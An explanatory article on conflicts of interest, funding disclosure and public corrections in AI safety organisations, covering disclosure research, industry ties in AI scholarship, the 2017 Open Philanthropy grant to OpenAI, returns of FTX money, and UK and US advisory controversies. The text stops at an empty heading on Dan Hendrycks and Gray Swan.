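# Conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and public corrections in AI safety organisations

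## What a conflict of interest is and what disclosure can do

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, companies and public bodies that study the dangers of artificial intelligence and advise others on what to do about them. They test models, fund research, brief governments and campaign for laws. Their income, staff or access to the technology often comes from people with a stake in their conclusions.

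Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test an AI company's models or review its safety claims from outside the company. Some are funded by grants and some charge the companies, but either way they need the companies to give them access to the models, often for free. A few funders support much of the field. The largest philanthropic one is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

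Think tanks, which write policy analysis, and advocacy groups, which press for particular rules, draw on the same foundations and on rich individuals. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in 2015, the same year he helped found OpenAI. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are funded by taxes, but they too need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. People also move between all these organisations. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research from 2026 that found former policymakers advising or working for major AI companies, and public officials who owned shares in regulated companies.

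### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway someone's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to sway it, whether or not it does. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses an older definition, in which a person has to exercise judgement on somebody else's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than usual. Someone who owns Anthropic shares and argues about AI online has such an interest but isn't exercising judgement on anyone else's behalf. The same shareholder would meet both conditions when advising a minister on AI.

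Under either wording, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) states that a conflict "does not imply wrongdoing", and adds that some conflicts must be eliminated while others only need to be managed.

Financial conflicts, the familiar kind, come from grants, fees and shares. Employment conflicts include those arising from a person's current job, a recent one or one they hope to get next. Personal conflicts involve spouses, relatives and close friends. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used a broad disclosure checklist that covered research funding, free computing or model access, present and past affiliations, shares, and family members who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors have to list these ties whether or not they think the ties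 affected the work. One author reported a job at the bank NatWest, and another reported that a Swiss public grant had covered about $70 of model use.

Those conflicts all belong to individuals. An institutional conflict belongs to the organisation, so changing its staff will not remove it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) give the example of Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that got about a third of its funding from industry and, by their account, stayed largely quiet about its funders' ethical problems. They concede that the money may not be the reason, but argue that it would be odd if the risk of losing a third of its income had no effect on what an institute did in public.

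People disagree about whether beliefs and career incentives count as conflicts of interest. More than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, accepts the core of the request but rejects the part about "close personal relationships" as too broad. Its main complaint is that the letter ignores the incentives of those who attack the industry. It argues that philosophers find it easier to publish criticism of AI than praise, and that some large foundations steer applicants towards their own politics. Similarly, an AI safety nonprofit whose donors fear catastrophe has a reason to find evidence of one.

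Non-financial interests also seem to reduce readers' trust, though less than money does. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they trusted a research finding, then told them something about the author and asked again. Trust fell by 17% on average when they learned of the author's political leanings, and by 27% when they learned of a fee or grant from an interested party.

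### Four remedies

The mildest remedy is disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on a piece of work about the ties behind it. The NatWest employee's line in the checklist is an example. Disclosure does not remove the tie, and readers must decide for themselves how much it matters.

Recusal keeps the person with the conflict out of the decision. For example, a journal editor who recently wrote a paper with a colleague passes that colleague's next manuscript to another editor. People don't always do this. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked at papers whose editors had ties to technology companies and found that in 11% of cases the editor had handled the work of a current or recent co-author. They found no editor without industry ties who had done so.

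Divestment removes a financial stake. For example, an engineer about to join a government testing institute might sell her Nvidia shares before her first day. This works well for listed shares, but stock in a private company can be hard to sell, and divestment cannot remove a conflict that comes from a former job or a marriage.

The last remedy is to refuse the money. An evaluator turns down a fee from the company whose model it is about to test, and takes a grant from somebody else or does without. Abdalla and Abdalla favour this approach for universities and borrow the word "sequestration" for it, meaning that a university ends the commercial relationship, or cuts it back severely, instead of declaring it and carrying on. They acknowledge that critical work on a company's systems is close to impossible unless the company grants access, so researchers who refuse every tie may have nothing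 to study. They therefore propose a law that forces companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

### What the law makes public

Anyone who wants to check an organisation's ties without asking it can turn to four sets of public records.

| Record | Who files it | What the public can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 (US) | Most tax-exempt nonprofits, yearly | Income, spending, pay of directors and top staff, grants to other US organisations, whether the nonprofit has a written conflict-of-interest policy | Donors' names, which go on an attachment, Schedule B, that most nonprofits may withhold |
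| Lobbying reports (US) | Lobbying firms and organisations with lobbyists on staff, quarterly | Clients, bills and issues, rounded spending, which chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted | Most of the donors behind a nonprofit's lobbying; campaigns aimed at the general public |
| EU Transparency Register | Groups that seek to influence EU institutions, with yearly updates | Interests, lobbying costs or total budget; for non-commercial groups, donors who give over €10,000 and over 10% of the budget | Smaller donors |
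| UK charity accounts | Registered charities, yearly | Income, spending, the trustees' report; in fuller accounts, dealings with trustees and other related parties | Most donors' names |

As an exception to the American rules, private foundations file a version of Form 990 that names their donors and lists every grant they make, so a reader can often find in a foundation's return what the recipient's return leaves out. This doesn't work when the money passes through a donor-advised fund, because the grant appears under the fund's own name, or when a billionaire gives through a limited liability company, which files no Form 990. Nonprofits that exist mainly to campaign, under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, no longer have to give their donors' names even to the tax authority, which is one way the backers of some AI advocacy groups stay anonymous.

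The records also take months to appear, while a model evaluation may shape headlines on the day it is published. A US nonprofit that takes the standard extension files its 2025 return in November 2026, and an English charity has ten months after its financial year ends to file.

More important, all four describe organisations rather than individual pieces of work. A reader will not learn from them which grant paid for which report, whether the staff own shares in the company they assessed, or whether that company lent its models for free. Readers depend on voluntary rules for that information. Medical journals have had such rules for decades, so their rules are the obvious comparison for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for calling an evaluation independent.

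### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine adopted its conflict-of-interest rules because researchers could measure the problem. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors. It covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

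Sponsored studies reported results in favour of the product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and conclusions in its favour 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76% of sponsored ones do. The Cochrane reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. On harms they had four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies reported favourable results more or less often.

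It is unclear where the bias comes from. The reviewers checked the usual weak points, such as how a trial assigned patients to groups and whether it left out outcomes, and found no difference between sponsored and independent studies. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of hiding who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something that standard quality checks don't cover, perhaps the choice of rival drug or the way the results are written up. There is some evidence that the write-up contributes, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of independent studies did.

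Animal research shows the same gap between results and conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-funded studies of these cholesterol drugs reported smaller effects than the others. Yet 18 of the 19 company-funded studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Sponsorship does not inflate every result, and a reader who assumes it does will sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

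Bias towards a sponsor may be weaker when a company shares the funding with others. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Where companies were the only funders, 92% of the results favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% where others also contributed. But companies may choose to fund alone the trials they think most likely to succeed, which could also explain the difference.

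How much the sponsorship effect applies to AI safety depends on how much freedom an evaluator has. Barrios and colleagues pooled the medical literature and found the effect far stronger in observational studies, where researchers work with whatever data they have, than in randomised trials with a fixed plan. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities looks more like an observational study, because the evaluator picks the tasks, the prompts, the number of attempts and the score that counts as worrying, often after seeing early results. On that reasoning, AI evaluations should be more exposed to a sponsor's influence than drug trials.

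In AI, the direction of the influence is harder to guess. A drug company wants its drug to work, while an AI company wants its model to look safe but may also want it to look powerful. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests that companies fund research on existential risk partly because it makes their product seem world-historically important. A philanthropic funder who believes the danger is great influences research in yet another direction. So if we applied the figure of 1.27 to AI research, we wouldn't know which conclusions the funding favoured.

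### What disclosure does to advisers

Disclosure is meant to let readers correct for any bias that sponsorship introduces into research. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in 2005 by having people estimate the value of coins in jars. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed its value and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

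The researchers varied how the advisers earned their money. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, estimators also saw a line in large bold type under the advice disclosing this incentive.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The hidden conflict inflated advice by $3.32 over the advisers' private estimates, and the disclosed conflict inflated it by more than $7. Students who read the warning discounted the advice by less than $2.50 more than unwarned students did, which was too little to offset the $4 difference between the disclosed and hidden conflicts. The warned students guessed less accurately and earned less than the unwarned ones.

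Cain and his co-authors propose two mechanisms. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Or they may feel that a warning has fulfilled their moral obligation and that a little bias is now acceptable, which the researchers call moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises later experiments in which they found strong support for moral licensing but mixed evidence for exaggeration, since a smaller group of advisers became more restrained.

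Sunita Sah repeated a follow-up version of the experiment, in which people estimate the selling prices of houses, and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. The evidence that disclosure harms the people being advised is weaker. The replication found little or no effect on the accuracy of their estimates, although disclosure left them financially worse off when Sah pooled the old and new data.

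Other laboratories have found the opposite, that disclosure made advice more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think this is because the advisers in those experiments knew the right answer within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly a lie, and the other players could often see it or punish it. In the coin-jar study, an adviser could always claim an honest mistake. Cain has an obvious interest in defending his own result, but the distinction is useful, and AI safety has cases of both kinds. Anyone with an account can rerun a benchmark on a public model and catch a false score. When a company states that its unreleased system poses "very low" risk and the data are confidential, outsiders can't check the claim, and the company could call any error an honest mistake, as the advisers could in the coin-jar study.

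Disclosure may help more when advisers can turn the conflict down, which nobody could do in the coin-jar study. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice. Advisers helped a partner guess the number of filled dots on a grid, and could choose to receive either $5 if the partner was accurate or $10 if the partner overshot by 100 dots or more. When the choice stayed secret, 63% took the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they would have to reveal it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8. In a further experiment, advisers who could choose whether to disclose behaved much like those who had to disclose, as long as their partners could see that they had kept silent.

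This may be the most practical of these results for AI safety. Consulting fees, speaking invitations and personal shareholdings are avoidable conflicts, and a rule that forces people to declare them may lead many to avoid them. But an evaluator cannot do the job without access to a company's unreleased models, so having to declare that access deters nobody, and the evaluator is in the same position as the coin-jar advisers.

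### What disclosure does to readers

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice to roll for prizes, and some advisers stood to gain if the other person chose the worse die. Among people advised to take the worse die, 52% followed the advice when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser had disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they followed it more often because refusing felt like calling the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased when the warning came from someone else, when people chose in private, and when they had time to think. Someone reading a published evaluation alone should therefore feel little pressure. An official who meets the same evaluator every month and has no other experts to call might feel a good deal of it.

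Trials disagree on whether readers trust research less when it discloses a conflict of interest. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians a made-up study of an antidepressant, and those who saw a version with several declared conflicts rated it about 31% less credible. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists in which a statement of industry funding made no detectable difference, with average credibility of 4.64 when the statement appeared and 4.76 when it did not. The psychiatrists did rate abstracts with positive results as clearly less credible than abstracts with negative ones. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that several conflicts listed together alarm readers, while a routine funding statement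 does not.

Even readers who take a disclosed conflict into account have to guess how much less to trust the work. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that only highly specialised experts can spot a biased opinion, and *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* repeats his objection when arguing against relying on declarations. The survey by Barrios and colleagues shows that readers' guesses are rough, since a consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37% and a fee a hundred times larger cut it by 44%.

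The survey's respondents were influenced most by how much control a company had over a study. Their trust fell by 52% when the company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when it supplied the data and gave up that right. Evaluators who work inside AI companies usually face a narrower form of this control, a redaction right, which lets the company remove confidential information before publication. The survey suggests that readers would rather know who could change the text than how much anyone earned. However, it measured whether people believed research, not whether the research was accurate, and its vignettes were about economics. Only 2% of the economists surveyed thought that their colleagues disclose conflicts properly.

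After two decades of such experiments, Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of merely revealing them.

### How common industry ties are in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known count of industry funding among AI academics. They searched the personal websites and CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for money from 14 technology companies, including OpenAI. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. The figure rose to 32 when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships.

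Those percentages leave out 16 of the 49 such professors in the four departments, because the websites had too little information about their funding. Measured against all 49, the shares drop to 39% and 65%. Among all AI professors with traceable funding, the share with direct company money was also 58%, so ethicists do not stand out. This fits better with companies funding AI research in general than with companies seeking out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot show any intent to influence, and that their comparison with the tobacco industry, which much of the paper relies on, is imperfect.

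Newer studies cover far more papers but use narrower definitions. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024, looking only at where the authors worked. Overall, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 more than one in three did. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, did not require authors to state their conflicts. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted funding that authors acknowledged in their papers. At ten top AI conferences, the industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They treat their figures as a lower bound because they count papers with no funding acknowledgement as unfunded.

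That bound may be far below the true figure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft that the journals' own rules covered. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed any link to industry in a conflict statement, an affiliation or an acknowledgement. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The researchers also checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records had captured just 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

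Social media research is probably closer to AI safety than medicine is. Its scientists also depend on a few companies to grant them access to what they study. Only 21% of the authors had any ties, but those who published most in the top journals almost always did. A similar pattern would not be surprising in AI safety, a small field in which the same few evaluators and funders appear repeatedly. But none of these counts covers safety nonprofits, and none compares what researchers with and without ties conclude about a model's safety, a comparison the Cochrane reviewers could make for drugs.

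Some of the counts cover which topics get studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. In AI, the AI Disclosures Project (2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and found that fewer than one in twenty of the corporate papers examined what happens once a system has real users. Companies may well study that question without publishing the results. A conflict statement does nothing about research that someone chose not to do or not to publish, because it appears only in published papers.

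## 2017 to 2024: ties between funders, AI companies and government advisers

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit little more than a year old. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote on its public grant page, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the money alone. The funder took no shares in OpenAI.

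Two sentences near the bottom of the page describe personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This was a frank statement, since few foundations tell the public whom their director lives with. Readers learned from it that the man taking the board seat was close to people at OpenAI, which was receiving the money. They could then treat the funder's praise with more caution, but they had to guess how much was warranted.

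The ties look more important given Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant. It wanted a close relationship with a group at the forefront of AI research, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say whether those two had advised on this grant, who had approved it, or whether Karnofsky had recused himself from the decision. It did say that OpenAI staff had reviewed the page before publication.

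The funder also counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs as a point in the grant's favour, because they would help the organisations talk to each other. The page therefore presents the same friendships as both an advantage and something to declare. Both descriptions are fair, because someone who knows a research group well can judge it better than a stranger but will also find it harder to turn down. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and the funder then proposed a partnership. That counts against the suspicion that friends at OpenAI asked for a board-level deal and got one, but it doesn't show that a funder without those friendships would have made the same offer.

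On the same page, Open Philanthropy worried about a different conflict. It was often reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget, since the grantee might come to depend on it and answer mainly to it. OpenAI had plenty of other income, but Open Philanthropy admitted that this was less true of the other groups it had supported in AI risk. Those groups therefore had the most reason to avoid displeasing it.

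### What the funder stopped publishing

By 2017 such detailed pages were already becoming less common. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) had announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. He contrasted it with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has to show its reasoning because it exists to make recommendations to the public. Open Philanthropy made its own decisions, he argued, and could share a lot without explaining each one. Explanations had also become time-consuming. Two blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. In policy work, a detailed page could help opponents anticipate what a grantee was about to do. The funder also cut back its use of the word "transparency", which it thought promised too much. It made an exception for OpenAI because the grant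 was so large and its structure so unusual.

From August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of personal ties, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most existing disclosures from its website, on the grounds that some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It left up a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, either because people had already discussed them in public or because readers needed them to understand the grant. On 12 August 2017, an outsider, riceissa (2017), made a table of the funder's grants and marked which ones carried a disclosure, so there is a partial record of what was once public.

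Open Philanthropy did at least announce the removal, and staff who investigate a grant must still report their ties to whoever approves it. There is a reasonable case for this. The approvers know the field, can ask questions and can refuse the grant, so they are much better placed to respond to a disclosed tie than the public or the students in the coin-jar experiment. The funder also argued that banning grants to acquaintances would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

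There are two arguments against the change. First, other donors follow a large funder's lead, which the policy partly accounts for by allowing publication where it would help others with their own giving. Second, internal disclosure is weakest when the person with the tie runs the organisation, as in 2017, because many of the colleagues who might object report to that person.

The rules have since become stricter. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grant investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be disclosure to the other approvers, an independent review or full recusal. The policy generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers instead. The OpenAI deal centred on a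 board seat, so it would go against that advice today.

An older version of the policy, published when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, had no section on board seats, but it gave the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. That came close to Karnofsky's situation, since Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, became a vice-president at OpenAI after the grant. She later co-founded Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company, and Karnofsky joined it after leaving the funder in 2024.

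The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies more heavily on recusal. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs LessWrong, an online forum central to AI safety, reported in 2024 that about half of the fund's recommenders had historically had to recuse themselves from its applications because they were friends with its staff. By its account, this substantially reduced the money it received. Its head, Oliver Habryka, also helped to manage another fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone never applied there. Lightcone was asking for donations when it wrote this, which gave it a strong incentive to emphasise the funding it had missed. Even so, in a field where most people know each other, strict recusal can leave a good applicant with very few people who are allowed to support it.

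### FTX money after November 2022

Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was on course to become one of the largest backers of AI safety. Fortune (2022) reported that he led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic. In February 2022 his charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to groups that study the dangers of AI. He was therefore a major investor in a frontier AI company while also funding researchers who might have to criticise it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

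Neither role was secret. But a funding statement identifies who gave the money, and after the collapse the question was whether it had been his to give. No ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have revealed this problem. The recipients could still control how openly they dealt with the money afterwards, and they differed greatly in how they did so.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, received $1.25 million in FTX funding. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC disclosed the sum and said that the money morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It said it would set the money aside until it knew how to return it responsibly, and promised to post an update. In 2024, ARC reported on the same page that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

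ARC was careful not to present its decision to return its grant as heroic. It had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap, and it thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants. It had also kept the option of changing its mind if FTX's customers unexpectedly got their money back. ARC returned the grant even though FTX's estate announced in 2024 that it expected to repay most customers in full, at November 2022 prices. The sale of the estate's Anthropic shares, which had risen sharply in value, helped to fund the repayments.

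A similar record exists outside AI safety. The news organisation ProPublica had taken money from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemics, and in 2022 it promised to return the money. In November 2023 it added a dated update to the top of its original announcement, saying it had reached an agreement to do so.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, was less forthcoming. On 25 October 2023, the FTX estate's lawyers asked a court for permission to subpoena it. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX had sent CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, more than five times ARC's grant. According to the court filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), CAIS had rejected requests for a voluntary account of the payments, and a phone call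 in August and emails in early October had not resolved the matter. The filing gives only the estate's side and was written to persuade a judge.

Lightcone's case suggests why a charity with nothing to hide might still keep quiet. Habryka wrote in a forum thread that it had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. He admitted leaving some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and by his account all of them advised him to wait, because the estate would use anything he told it against him. He later thought the silence had been something of a mistake, and that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

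Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, which the estate rejected without a counter-offer. The estate sued on 13 May 2024. The court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the case as a claim for fraudulent transfer against Lightcone and its legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality. In such a claim, the fraud can be entirely the donor's. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that a company gave away in the two years before it failed, if the company either meant to cheat its creditors or was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A charity gives its donor nothing of similar value, so it is vulnerable to these claims even when it acted in good faith.

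The FTX estate sought nearly $5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) repeated the estate's claim that the money had helped to buy Lightcone's conference centre in Berkeley. Habryka denied this. He said the total included a $1 million deposit that FTX had put up for the purchase, and that Lightcone had never owned the deposit, which was probably still with the escrow company. He answered questions from the *Guardian*, which broke the story, only after it had published its article.

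In its 2024 appeal for donations, Lightcone reported that it had returned about half of what FTX gave it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Habryka put the FTX funding at $4 million, which would mean about $2 million went to the estate and $600,000 to lawyers. Most of the settlement money came from Jaan Tallinn, another safety funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together they contributed $1.7 million, and Tallinn planned to recover $1.29 million of it by halving his future donations to Lightcone. Open Philanthropy had earlier refused to give Lightcone any money to repay FTX.

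People in the same forum thread disagreed about what Lightcone owed. Habryka thought that the law treated nonprofits unfairly and that its existing protection for gifts from individuals should extend to gifts from foundations and companies. Another participant replied that the charity had at least got some work done with the money, while the victims had received nothing, and that a wider exemption would tempt failing companies to give away their creditors' funds. Effective Ventures is the parent charity of several groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It repaid all of the roughly $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. But a charity that has already spent a grant can only repay it with money that other donors gave for other purposes.

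ABI (2023), citing Reuters, described researchers among the smaller recipients who were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

### The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK AI Security Institute, and recruited people with inside knowledge of the AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic. He had disclosed the stake that April in a *Financial Times* essay that warned of a race towards "God-like AI". To address the conflict of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build frontier AI models.

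The other members attracted more criticism. The Citizens, a campaigning journalism nonprofit, looked into their backgrounds and published its findings in Byline Times that October, shortly before the government's AI safety summit. The article, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, describes four people with ties to companies or to effective altruism.

Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment company he had co-founded. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in the company in 2017 and 2022. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, had founded Mila, a Montreal research institute that had received $10 million from Google since 2016. According to the longer report by The Citizens, Bengio was also a research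 adviser to ServiceNow, a software company that supplied several British public bodies. David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

The other expert researcher was Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the government had just announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. His nonprofit, ARC, was also one of the Taskforce's partner organisations, and Karnofsky advised it. The Citizens noted that Christiano had been living with Karnofsky and advising Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then Christiano's employer. Its report links to the disclosure section of the 2017 grant page as the source. Two sentences that Open Philanthropy had chosen to leave online were helping outsiders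 trace connections inside a government body six years later. This is a good reason to publish such disclosures, though it may also make funders reluctant to do so.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. *Byline Times* wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, which suggests income, but grants to academics normally pay for students, staff and equipment. Google's money went to Bengio's institute, making it an institutional conflict of the sort Abdalla and Abdalla described at Toronto's Vector Institute. Clifford's tie was more direct, because the founders of a company the Taskforce would be testing had invested in his own business. The Citizens also treated membership of effective altruism as a conflict in itself. It believed that the movement and the technology companies were together diverting attention from present harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation.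 Selling shares would not have resolved this objection, because it concerned what the Taskforce had decided to study.

*Byline Times* asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the Taskforce, whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The question mattered because early employees of AI companies often hold equity worth far more than a salary. The department did not respond. The government had stated in general terms that Hogarth and the department were responsible for dealing with any conflicts affecting the chair, and that all appointments would follow the department's usual policy. *Byline Times* asked what this meant in practice and again got no answer. Christiano may have had no stake, or he may have declared one privately and stayed away from work on OpenAI, but outsiders could not tell.

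### Horizon fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico raised similar questions about Washington, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists across the US government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that recruits fellows, pays their salaries and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some fellows worked for lawmakers and committees that were drafting rules for AI.

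Open Philanthropy had listed its grants to Horizon in its public database, so the facts Politico connected were already available. But someone meeting a congressional aide would not normally check who paid the aide's salary. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms, and towards rules that large AI companies could comply with more easily than small companies could. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement itself and argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon replied that its programme did not promote particular policies.

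Both could be right. A funder doesn't need to instruct anyone if the people who apply for its fellowships already tend to share its concerns. But Congress has few technical staff and has used outside fellows for decades. In December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices under another scheme. If Congress had applied the watchdog's rule to everybody, it would have lost much of its AI expertise in the year it most needed it. Congress could more easily have made offices state who pays each fellow, but the Horizon fellowship carried on as before.

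In December 2023, Politico also reported on the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and other emerging technologies. Its staff had also helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. RAND confirmed its staff's involvement and defended it as the normal work of an institution that advises policymakers.

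Here too the grants were public, but RAND's part in the drafting was not widely known until Politico wrote about it. The objection was that a private funder with strong views on AI risk had gained a way to influence a presidential order. How much influence it had is hard to judge, because Biden's officials could have rejected any of RAND's suggestions, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worried about the dangers of new technologies long before 2023. Open Philanthropy later listed a 2025 gift to RAND of $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. An unrestricted gift gives the donor less control over any particular study, but it also makes the relationship depend heavily on one person's judgement, and RAND's readers can't easily tell which reports the money paid for.

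Matheny did give up another tie, his position as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. He stepped down in December 2023, several weeks after the release of the executive order, which would apply to Anthropic. Anthropic gave the reason as possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

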